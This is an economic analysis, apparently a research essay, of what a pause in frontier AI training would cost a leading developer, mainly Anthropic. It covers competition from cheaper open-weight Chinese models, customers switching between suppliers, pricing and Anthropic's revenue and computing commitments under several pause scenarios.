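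The paused developer gets some relief because its own serving costs are also falling. Faster chips and better software for running models help every seller, and a pause in training need not interrupt these improvements. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the gains in serving can be much larger than chips' raw speed suggests. If a developer's costs fell as fast as the market price, it would keep the same percentage margin but earn fewer dollars from each task.

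### What could slow the followers

The calculations so far assume that the followers improve at a constant pace, but that pace may depend partly on the leaders. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models comes from abilities extracted from American ones. This supports Artzi's suggestion that such rivals depend on the leaders' spending.

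Even so, a joint pause would protect the leaders less than that dependence implies. A paused developer would still sell its best model, so followers could keep collecting that model's answers until they reached its level. They would lack better answers to copy only when they tried to overtake it. To protect its existing lead, the developer would have to make copying harder, for example by closing the accounts of customers it suspected of copying. Copying may also pass on some skills poorly. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking.

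Access to chips limits Chinese developers more directly. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in China, while 72% is in the United States. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by renting chips in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent chips abroad.

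Longer gaps between releases would matter because the lag grows every day until the next one. A developer that is two months behind on launch day and releases a model every six months is eight months behind just before its next launch. If it released only once a year, with the same lag on launch day, it would fall 14 months behind. But the paused leader would get the extra six months only if every other publisher of open-weight models slowed down too. Further training of existing models, which produced Kimi K3.1 Pro, could also fill part of the gap.

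More developers may follow Meta in keeping their strongest models closed. Epoch's records show that Alibaba already offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API. Raschka's figures suggest that if all Chinese developers had done the same, the best remaining open-weight model from a US company would have been Amazon's Ergo, and the lag on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93. A paused developer's product would then stay ahead of open-weight models for roughly twice as long.

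It is not clear that this will happen. The House committee describes the release of open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent on the models. It also finds that efforts to earn money from the models have begun. That could push developers to keep releasing weights, which attract users, or to close their models, which makes them easier to charge for. Amazon's release adds a wealthy American company to those publishing open weights.

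Followers also make progress through their own research. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed US official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about a seventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the OpenAI figure speculative. These estimates fit either account, because DeepSeek may have saved computing power by finding better methods, by learning from other models' answers, or both. To the extent that it found better methods, a pause by American developers would not slow it down.

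None of these limits would help a paused leader much during a six-week delay, because followers already have models in training and chips in use. Moonshot published its newest weights only last month. If chip controls or fewer open-weight releases do lengthen a leader's advantage, they will mainly benefit a developer that pauses for half a year or more.

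## What customers do when a cheaper open-weight model is good enough

In July 2026, a million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable and 87 cents from DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from $3.48 in April. Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, lists GLM-5.2 at $4.40 and Kimi K3 at $15, which is expensive for a Chinese model. Fable cost more than three times as much as K3 and 57 times as much as V4 Pro.

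Many customers have stayed with closed developers even though open-weight models have long been cheaper per token, partly because the price per token poorly predicts what a whole job costs.

### The cost of a finished job

K3's heavy token use reduces its price advantage, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's did in CAISI's tests. HFS Research's *LLM rivals bunch up on performance* reports that K3 produced about 1.9 times as many output tokens as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's tests. K3's list price was $15 per million output tokens, half of Sol's $30. Output that cost $30 from Sol would therefore have cost about $28.50 from K3, a discount of about 5% instead of 50%. K3 keeps more of its advantage on input tokens, for which it charged $3 per million against Sol's $5. OpenAI also offered a cheaper model from the same family, GPT-5.6 Terra, which Analytics Vidhya's *July 2026 AI Releases* (2026)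 lists as the middle model at $15 per million output tokens, the same price as K3.

Customers pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones, and they have to check the results to find the failures. If *a* is the price of one attempt, *h* is the cost of checking it and *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, a finished task costs (*a* + *h*) / *s* on average. Suppose an open-weight model costs 10 cents per attempt at a software repair and succeeds 60% of the time, while a closed model costs $1 and succeeds 90% of the time. If an automatic test checks each result for free, a working repair costs an average of 17 cents with the open model and $1.11 with the closed one. If an engineer spends $3 worth of time on each check, the averages rise to $5.17 and $4.44, and the closed model is cheaper.

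Cheap models therefore save the most where a computer can check the work, as it often can in programming. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5, which the coding company Cursor made by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. In Artificial Analysis's coding tests, Composer cost 44 cents a task in Cursor's own tool, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost $4.14 in Claude Code, about nine times as much. However, Opus was set to its highest reasoning effort, and Composer ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index.

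Prices have changed since July. In late September, OpenAI launched new models that Altman advertised as "half the price per token, and even less per task". It also halved the price of new models for customers buying through intermediaries such as OpenRouter. But the price gap that Nicolas measured on OpenRouter was wider in October than in January.

### How much work goes to open-weight models

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) matched daily prices and usage for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 with benchmark scores. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science and, weighted by use, cost 87% less. Yet they handled only about 20% of the tokens and brought in 4% of the revenue.

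Some customers were paying more for a model that scored lower. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 235B scored 75% on a science test and cost 18 cents per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2, yet customers used it far more. Nagle and Yue calculated that average prices would have fallen by about 70% if, in each week of the summer of 2025, customers had switched from closed models to open ones wherever an open one was both better and cheaper. Scaled up to the whole market, the saving for 2025 would have been $24.8 billion.

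The scaling is the weakest step, because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market or less, and Nagle and Yue say that treating it as typical is a very strong assumption. They also note that customers could have got some of the saving by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. Their more robust result is that customers used open models 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores. Customers evidently either value something that benchmarks don't measure or don't know about the alternatives, and the data can't be used to tell which.

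Other researchers have found a similar price gap but a less stable market share. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score. They found that the open share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue never found it above about 30% that summer. Both teams used OpenRouter data, so the difference must come from how they counted, perhaps from how they treated free requests.

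*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), OpenRouter's own study of records covering 100 trillion tokens, puts open models' share of usage at about one third in late 2025. Usage of open models jumped when a strong one came out and stayed higher afterwards, which suggests that customers were using the models regularly and not just trying them. OpenRouter did the study with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in the company.

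The share has since grown a lot. By mid-2026, open-weight models handled 69% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to a snapshot that the investor Tunguz analysed in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Gordon reports that in one week of July, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens that US companies used on OpenRouter.

Closed developers have kept most of the revenue on this marketplace despite losing most of the volume. If closed models handle 31% of tokens and cost 6.2 times as much per token as open models, Nicolas's ratio for October, their developers collect about 74% of the revenue. At January's price ratio of 4.3, they would collect about 66%.

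OpenRouter also attracts the customers most likely to switch models. Its users are mainly app developers and young companies, and they chose a service that makes switching easy. About half of their recent usage in Demirer and colleagues' data was programming. The data leave out ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions and large companies' direct contracts with developers, which inflates open-weight models' share. They also leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, which lowers it. Tunguz says open models are still a fraction of all AI use.

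ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) cites a survey by the research firm IDC of 260 decision-makers at US firms with more than 1,000 staff. In the survey, 47% said their firm used a Chinese model for at least one purpose, but only one in five reported extensive use.

### Why so many customers pay more

Customers need different amounts of ability for different jobs. Demirer and colleagues compared the average benchmark scores of the models that OpenRouter's customers used for each kind of work in late 2025. On an index where the best model scored above 0.7, the average was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Even at the 90th percentile of tokens, customers used models that scored about 0.6, so most of the work went to models weaker than the best one on sale, closed or open.

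*How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts that customers who get little value from a model will take the cheap open one, while those who get a lot will stay with the closed developer's premium product. The developer should therefore cut its price for the customers in between, who might choose either. During a pause, that middle group would grow as open-weight models improved, and the developer would have to offer discounts to more of its customers.

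Benchmarks may also understate what customers get from the top closed models. In *What comes next with open models*, Interconnects argues that many of the closed models' most impressive improvements don't appear in public tests. If so, some of the customers who looked irrational in Nagle and Yue's data were paying for quality that the benchmarks didn't measure.

Habit also plays a part. Demirer and colleagues used records of individual companies from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and found that just over half used a single model in any given month. The share using several rose from about 25% to 50% in two years, but most of those companies still gave more than 90% of their work to one model. The researchers conclude that companies were mostly experimenting with the others. Azure's closed models came mainly from OpenAI at the time, so these records offer little evidence about moves between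 OpenAI and Anthropic.

The same study suggests that a pause would interrupt customers' upgrades from one of a developer's models to the next. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was barely affected. Anthropic's customers clearly did not regard the old model as good enough once a better one existed, but we can't tell from this how long they would have waited if Anthropic had had nothing new to sell.

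A paused developer could try to keep its customers by cutting prices, but Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that this would be expensive. They found that when one of several hosts selling the same open-weight model cut its price by 10%, its usage rose by about 12%, so its revenue hardly changed. Part of that gain came from other hosts, so if every seller cut prices together, usage would grow by less and revenue would fall, at least in the short run. The estimate covers only hosts of open-weight models, and customers of closed models may respond differently.

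### Companies that split the work

Many companies that adopt open-weight models keep a closed one for difficult work. DoorDash's chief technology officer told Gordon that the company gives "lower-level work" in coding to Kimi. Coinbase's chief executive said in June that the company had halved its AI spending by steering employees towards Kimi and GLM.

Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, had 1,000 agents running on one of Anthropic's best models under a subscription that cost $200 per employee. Anthropic then stopped customers from using its subscriptions with other companies' agent software. Telnyx's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that paying for each use would have cost about $100,000 a day, according to ChinaTechNews. Telnyx now runs 1,400 agents on Z.ai's open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude Fable plans their work and OpenAI's Sol reviews it, so Anthropic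 kept Telnyx as a customer but lost nearly all of its volume.

The legal software company Harvey has tested this arrangement on its own benchmark. Fireworks AI, which hosts and trains open-weight models, reports a trial in which GLM 5.1 did the work and decided when to call Claude Opus 4.7 for advice. The table compares that set-up with Opus alone and with a version of Kimi K2.6 that Fireworks trained on examples of the benchmark's tasks.

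| Set-up | Tasks fully passed, out of 100 | Total cost | Cost per task passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 | $68 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus as adviser | 18 | $368 | $20 |
| Kimi K2.6 after extra training | 15 | $84 | $5.60 |

A difference of one to four tasks in 100 could easily be chance, but the difference in cost is far too large to be. The $84 probably leaves out the extra training, and a company would have to spread that cost over many tasks. All three set-ups failed at least part of more than 80% of the tasks, so a law firm would still need people to check the output, and their time could cost much more than the model.

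Harvey says it built Tenet, its first open-weight model, with Fireworks by giving Kimi K3 extra training for long legal tasks. In June, Applied Compute reported in *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) that the version of GLM-5.1 it trained for Harvey met 91% of the benchmark's grading criteria, more than either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 at high settings. Fireworks and Applied Compute both sell this service, and training a model for one benchmark makes it look better there than it would elsewhere. Still, a customer with a narrow job can make an open-weight model good enough without it matching the leader at everything.

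Cursor's comparison involves open weights less directly. By Cursor's own account, the task was to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, though ChinaTechNews describes it as building a web browser from scratch. One set of agents planned the work and another carried it out. Using GPT-5.5 for both roles cost $10,565. Using Claude Opus 4.8 for the planning and Composer 2.5 for the rest cost $1,339, and Cursor judged the results to be of similar quality.

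The Decoder reports that the planner in the cheaper version, Anthropic's model, produced a small share of the tokens but accounted for two thirds of the cost. Anthropic therefore earned about $890 on a job for which OpenAI would have charged more than $10,000. A closed model still did the most valuable part of the work, but closed developers' income from the job fell by more than 90%.

However, most of that saving did not require open weights. Grok 4.5, a closed model from SpaceX, did the whole job for $1,928. Composer began as an open-weight model, but customers can get it only from Cursor. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor for more than $60 billion, so Cursor has an interest in both cheaper options.

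### Whether another closed developer is the greater threat

Anthropic's largest known losses of work in autumn 2026 were to OpenAI. *AI: Anthropic’s Margin, OpenAI’s Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes reporting by The Information on several of them. At Rippling, which makes personnel software, Anthropic's share of engineers' AI coding work fell from 57% in May to 18% by late October, while OpenAI's rose from 16% to 52%. Rippling wanted to cut costs, and its chief executive said OpenAI had proved cheaper.

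Together the two companies had 73% of Rippling's coding work in May and 70% in October. Anthropic lost 39 percentage points over that period, while all suppliers other than these two, including any that sell open-weight models, gained a combined three points.

Replit, which sells a coding application, had planned to stay with Anthropic. But Anthropic would not renew an earlier discount unless Replit promised to spend more, and OpenAI offered more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year. Replit moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI. Changing the code took hours and changing its products took a few days, less time than it had spent negotiating its previous contract with Anthropic.

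OpenAI has used smaller offers in the same way. It offered DataCamp, a training company, 40% off if it would also replace Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It gave a US bank that had begun moving some work to Claude twice as many ChatGPT seats, 500 in all, for the same price of roughly $40,000 a year. Parekh wrote in an earlier post that CodeRabbit, which reviews software and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, bought mostly from Anthropic in the spring and now buys mostly from OpenAI.

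These cases show that a customer can move very large sums between closed developers within weeks, but they come from reporting on customers who switched, so we can't use them to estimate how many stayed. Replit and CodeRabbit are also unusually sensitive to price, because they sell products built on AI and every dollar they save on models adds to their profit.

Closed developers can also win work back from open-weight models by releasing cheaper models. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall in open models' share in late 2025 largely to Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed coding model from xAI. Anthropic released a lower-cost model in July 2026. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that by September, business customers at a conference were crediting both open-weight models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with keeping their costs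 down.

Open-weight models may still have helped cause the price war, as Patience's argument about who sets the price suggests. HFS Research noted in July that the best score on Artificial Analysis's index had not risen since 9 June, the longest standstill of the year up to then, and that sellers were under growing pressure to compete on price. OpenAI cut its prices within a few months. But OpenAI also had a simpler motive, because it was behind Anthropic in sales to businesses and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Without knowing OpenAI's internal reasoning, no one can say how much of the price cuts was a response to Chinese models.

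The source of the discounts would hardly matter to a developer that paused alone. A closed rival would threaten it sooner than open-weight models would, because the rival can offer similar quality, contracts and support from the first day.

A joint pause would stop the rival's models from improving, but the rival could still cut its prices. OpenAI took Rippling's and Replit's work with price cuts, and it could make the same offers while its training was halted. It might find this easier, since chips that had been training new models could serve customers instead. Competition law would also prevent the paused companies from agreeing to keep their prices up. A joint pause might therefore protect the leaders' market share better than their profit margins.

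### What slows customers down

Replit's few hours of work are close to the minimum for switching models. Most companies face other obstacles, some of which make switching to an open-weight model harder than switching to another closed one.

Distrust of Chinese developers is the clearest example of what can keep customers from switching to a cheaper model that is good enough. Congress is investigating Airbnb and Cursor over their use of Chinese models. An analyst at the research firm Gartner warned that a company that names a Chinese model in its products will at best invite suspicion, and at worst damage its reputation and face objections from customers' purchasing departments. ChinaTechNews reports that, as of late July, the main AI services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not support the new Chinese open-weight models. A company that buys everything through one of those clouds would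 have needed a new supplier to use them.

Some of the distrust is misplaced. Data sent to a model go to whoever hosts it, which need not be its developer, yet Nagle and Yue met organizations that believed foreign agents might intercept their requests even if the model ran on local machines. Airbnb says it uses only a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved providers in the United States. But a US host does not remove every concern, because a model may have learned political bias or security flaws in training, and those would remain wherever it ran.

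Data rules can work against the closed developer instead. Harvey warns its customers that Anthropic may process data from the Fable models in ways that differ from what Harvey's existing contracts promise. Eligible customers can use the models without Anthropic keeping their data, but only under a temporary exemption. A law firm that ran an open-weight model itself would not need that exemption. Foreign customers have another reason to want control over the models they use. In June, US officials briefly cut off some users outside the country from Fable and Mythos, another Anthropic model. Days later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 with the message that nobody should be able to withdraw access to advanced AI.

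Contracts delay a customer's move to a cheaper model more reliably than they prevent it. Large customers promise to spend a certain amount in return for a discount, typically about 15% at Anthropic. Managers at three software firms told The Information that Anthropic ends the discount as soon as the customer reaches the limit in its contract. A customer that had been paying 85 cents for a dollar's worth of tokens then pays the full dollar, an increase of about 18%. OpenAI gives customers the rest of the month and one more to negotiate. Anthropic's customers are therefore tied to it until they reach the limit, and then have a strong reason to ask other sellers for a price. During a pause, Anthropic would be asking them to renew for an ageing model.

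Rolfes expected Claude Code to hold customers because it is built into their systems. Hundreds of engineers at Rippling moved most of their AI coding work away from it in about five months, which counts against this. OpenAI evidently thinks the tool matters, since it made DataCamp's discount depend on dropping Claude Code. Atomicwork, which automates IT support, is using free credits to train its new engineers on Codex, but it still expects to spend about $2 million on Claude Code this year and almost $300,000 on Codex. Customers like Atomicwork leave gradually, and most of them would still be switching when a six-week delay ended.

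Reliability may be the most lasting obstacle to adopting open-weight models, because service can vary widely between hosts of the same model. Demirer and colleagues found that in 14% of cases, a host took more than five times as long to begin its answer as the fastest host of the same model. A customer that trains its own version, as Harvey did, needs specialists and has to repeat some of the work when a better base model comes out. Companies with a lot of repetitive work can most easily justify that expense, and their departure would also reduce a paused developer's token volume the most.

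## How much revenue and profit a pause would cost

Anthropic is the best company for estimating the cost of a pause because it had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares in November 2026. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million.

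The operating loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, Anthropic earned about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) attributes $21.9 billion of it to changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar financing. Those changes mostly reflect the company's rising valuation and used no cash.

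OpenAI has published nothing comparable. Patience reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue (one month's sales multiplied by 12) turned out in October to be closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion widely reported before. OpenAI and Anthropic also calculate such figures differently, so the estimates below rely mainly on Anthropic's.

### Training and serving costs

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. A pause could save only the part spent on training and the research behind it, and published figures differ on its size.

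Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research, a total of $12.1 billion. But Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, puts all computing and infrastructure at 55% of first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, or about $9 billion. The totals probably differ because the $9.7 billion includes researchers' pay and other research costs.

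The gross margins that Nicolas cites give a rougher split. At a margin of 85%, the direct cost of serving customers was $2.4 billion, which matches Kahn's figure. At 65%, it was $5.7 billion. That leaves $3.3 billion to $6.6 billion of the $9 billion in computing spending, or 36% to 73%, for research, training and Anthropic's own use of Claude. If the shares were the same in the third quarter, this work cost $3.6 billion to $7.2 billion. Even a full pause would not save all of it, since safety research and smaller experiments would continue.

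### A one-year pause

Suppose Anthropic had begun a year-long full pause on 1 October 2026. If revenue starts from $17 billion a quarter and changes at a constant quarterly rate *g*, the year's total in billions of dollars is 17 × [(1 + *g*) + (1 + *g*)² + (1 + *g*)³ + (1 + *g*)⁴].

Without a pause, Anthropic would bring in $109.5 billion if its revenue grew 20% a quarter. With a pause, it would bring in $68 billion if revenue stayed flat, or $52.6 billion if revenue shrank 10% a quarter. Of the $56.9 billion lost in the shrinking case, $41.5 billion is missed growth and $15.4 billion is existing business that went elsewhere.

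The table gives the loss, in billions of dollars, for other rates.

| Quarterly growth without a pause | Sales grow 5% a quarter during the pause | Sales stay flat | Sales shrink 10% a quarter | Sales shrink 20% a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 18.8 | 34.2 | 46.6 |
| 20% | 32.6 | 41.5 | 56.9 | 69.4 |
| 30% | 59.8 | 68.7 | 84.1 | 96.6 |

The estimate depends more on how fast Anthropic would have grown than on how many customers it would lose. Raising assumed growth from 10% to 30% adds about $50 billion to the loss, while assuming that sales fall 20% a quarter instead of staying flat adds about $28 billion.

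Recent figures support a growth rate of roughly 20%. Anthropic reports a run rate, which is 28 days of usage income multiplied by 13, plus a month of subscription income multiplied by 12 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, 2026). The run rate was $65 billion in July (Blodget, *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, 2026), and by November the company was reporting $81 billion (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026). If the new figure describes October, the run rate grew by about 25% in three months.

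That growth was very uneven. Blodget estimated in mid-October that revenue had barely risen between July and September, so most of the increase must have come in a single month. Ehsan also points to a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply.

Before the October jump was known, Cape Fear Advisors projected Anthropic's revenue for the same four quarters in two ways. It estimated $81.7 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, and $193.6 billion if revenue grew every quarter by the third quarter's 47%. The lower estimate now looks too pessimistic, because Anthropic would take in about $81 billion in a year even without growing beyond its latest run rate. The higher estimate would require revenue to more than quadruple in a year.

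There is less evidence on how sales would change during a pause. The closest thing to a test is the summer of 2026, when Anthropic's products lost ground. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that people disliked three successive Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Sales stayed roughly level in those months, which fits the flat column. But Anthropic was still releasing models, and sales could do worse in a real pause. Blodget also grants that the stall may have come from a summer lull or a shortage of computing capacity, in which case it shows little about customers' patience.

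In a bad case, customers might leave as fast as Rippling did. Anthropic's share of Rippling's AI coding work fell by roughly half every three months between May and October. If a fifth of Anthropic's business left at that pace and the rest held steady, total sales would fall by about 10% in the first three months, or about 20% if two fifths left. Anthropic's total revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, despite Rippling's departure.

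A few large customers alone could cause the same fall. Patience cites a Wall Street Journal report that two customers supplied about a fifth of first-half revenue. If they still do, and each buys about the same amount, losing one would immediately cut sales by about 10%. Contracts would offer limited protection, because about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. According to Kahn, in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in that quarter.

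If only one company paused, a reasonable guess is that its sales would stay flat for the first quarter or so, and a 10% quarterly decline is plausible after that. A 20% decline every quarter would cut sales by 59% in a year, and nothing that has happened to Anthropic so far suggests a drop that steep.

The loss would continue after training resumed. If sales grew 20% a quarter, Anthropic's quarterly revenue would reach $35.3 billion by the end of the year, compared with $17 billion if sales stayed flat and $11.2 billion if they shrank by 10% a quarter. A new model would take months to train before it could begin to close that gap.

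### A delay of about six weeks

A short delay might simply make everything happen later. If revenue returns to its old growth path after a delay of *d* quarters, the delay lowers revenue in each later quarter by a fraction 1 − (1 + *g*)^(−*d*), where *g* is the quarterly growth rate. For a delay of half a quarter, or about six and a half weeks, the reduction is 4.7% with 10% growth, 8.7% with 20% growth and 12.3% with 30% growth.

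A loss of 8.7% of the year's $109.5 billion in revenue would be $9.5 billion. The loss is this large, for a delay that no customer would notice at the time, because the calculation assumes that Anthropic never catches up. If sales instead stayed flat for half a quarter and returned to their old path as soon as the late model went on sale, the loss at today's revenue would be only about $400 million.

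Anthropic's delay should fall between those figures, because other research would continue. If that research recovered half of the lost time, revenue would be about 4.5% lower in each later quarter, a loss of $4.9 billion over the year. Catching up fully would be easier if customers postponed spending until the new model was released, and harder if they signed with OpenAI.

The same method gives a rough figure for OpenAI's September halt, which lasted between six and eleven days. On revenue of $12.5 billion a quarter growing at 20%, a delay of that length would cost between $150 million and $270 million in each later quarter. The halt would cost nothing if it did not postpone a product, and OpenAI has not said whether it did.

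### What a pause would save

Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it (Deutscher, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, 2026), so it has already ordered most of what would arrive during a one-year pause. It also has little construction of its own to cancel. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, and that by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started.

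Anthropic's firmest contracts are with the large cloud companies. It must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver, so supplier delays would postpone them. Zinner writes that Anthropic can leave these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach.

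Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are much easier to leave. It has agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion through 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave one agreement by early April and the other by the end of May. By the end of September 2027, it would have avoided four to six months of payments, worth $12 billion to $19 billion. That is 30% to 45% of the $41.5 billion it would lose if sales stayed flat.

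Anthropic could also use the training chips for other work. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on capacity bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its longer contracts. Research and training used computing worth $3.6 billion to $7.2 billion that quarter, so chips freed by a pause might have replaced most or all of the short-notice purchases. If they had replaced all of them, Anthropic's adjusted profit would have been about $7.5 billion, or 44% of revenue instead of 15%.

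The switch is technically possible. Forlini (2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) describes software that lets Anthropic move work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But the benefit depends on Anthropic having more customers than it can otherwise serve, so it would shrink if a long pause drove customers away.

Anthropic might resell spare capacity if its contracts allow it. The price it paid for extra chips in the third quarter suggests that it could easily find buyers in a similar market. But other AI developers would be among the most likely buyers, and selling to them would help them overtake Anthropic if it paused alone.

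Anthropic's six-week delay saves little. About six weeks of computing for all research and training costs $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion, and the delay frees only the part reserved for pretraining.

### Whether Anthropic could pay its bills

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It has to pay $69.8 billion of this in the 12 months to the end of September 2027, the year used in the worked example. Cape Fear Advisors reports that only $4.3 billion of that year's payments are conditional or come from contracts that can be cancelled. The amounts in its breakdown are too small to include a full year of SpaceX payments, so the total appears to include them only until Anthropic can leave that contract.

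Anthropic's other running costs, excluding pay in shares, were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter. If they stayed at that level, the year's total bills would be about $88 billion. The table compares that total with revenue during a pause, in billions of dollars.

| Sales during the pause | Revenue | Revenue minus bills |
|---|---|---|
| Grow 5% a quarter | 76.9 | −11 |
| Stay flat | 68.0 | −20 |
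| Shrink 10% a quarter | 52.6 | −36 |
| Shrink 20% a quarter | 40.1 | −48 |

These figures are rough because some costs, such as cloud marketplace fees, would fall with sales. Without a pause, Anthropic would have $21 billion left from revenue of $109.5 billion, but it would spend most of the remainder on keeping the SpaceX chips.

The company could afford any of these shortfalls for a year. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $91.6 billion from its public share sale and another $26 billion from seven technology companies, before expenses. That makes about $264 billion in total. Mowshowitz calculates that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

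A longer stall would be much more dangerous because the bills grow. EconoTimes reports that $447.5 billion of the commitments are due by the end of 2030. After the first year, the payments average $116 billion a year, far more than Anthropic earns now. If sales stayed at $68 billion a year and other costs did not change, Anthropic would use up about $237 billion by the end of 2030, nearly all of its reserves.

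The bill could be smaller. About $210 billion of the payments expected after September 2027 come from agreements that are cancellable or conditional, for example on the supplier finding financing. If all of that money was scheduled before 2031 and Anthropic never had to pay it, its average bill would drop to about $52 billion a year, and flat sales would almost cover its costs. Anthropic can't count on this, because many of the conditions are outside its control. The total also excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of likely computing payments.

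A pause could also cut off some of Anthropic's financing. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets targets for its revenue over the previous 12 months, but Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic has always beaten the targets, according to Zinner, but it might miss them after a year of flat or falling sales.

### Whether each model has time to pay for itself

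Sevilla and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 had earned back at most 40% of its research costs when OpenAI replaced it. Anthropic's models seem to recover their costs much faster. Models it released from April through September earned more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, or at least $13.6 billion. At gross margins of 65% to 85%, that left $8.8 billion to $11.5 billion after direct costs. Kahn puts Anthropic's research costs for the first half of the year at $9.7 billion. In one quarter, new models therefore covered roughly 90% to 120% of six months of research costs, before marketing and administration. The comparison is imperfect because some of that research was for later models, and some of the new models had already earned money in the second quarter.

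On these figures, Anthropic does not need a pause to recover its costs, because its current models have mostly paid for themselves. Nearly everything those models earned during a pause, beyond the cost of serving them, would therefore go towards the company's other expenses. The figures also support Amodei's claim that each model is profitable on its own, at least for Anthropic in 2026.

The 80% figure does not show that sales would collapse once the models aged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took much of its usage from the previous Claude model, and those customers might well have stayed with the older model if they had nothing new to move to. A pause would instead endanger new business, since Anthropic credits its third-quarter growth to releases that brought in more customers and usage.

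### Pausing alone and pausing together

If Anthropic paused alone and its sales shrank by 10% a quarter instead of growing by 20%, it would lose $56.9 billion in the year. In a joint pause, its sales might still grow, because no closed rival would have a better model and many businesses would still be finding uses for the existing ones. If they grew by 5% a quarter, Anthropic would lose $32.6 billion, about $24 billion less than if it paused alone. Nobody has observed either the 10% decline or the 5% growth, so the difference could be much larger or smaller.

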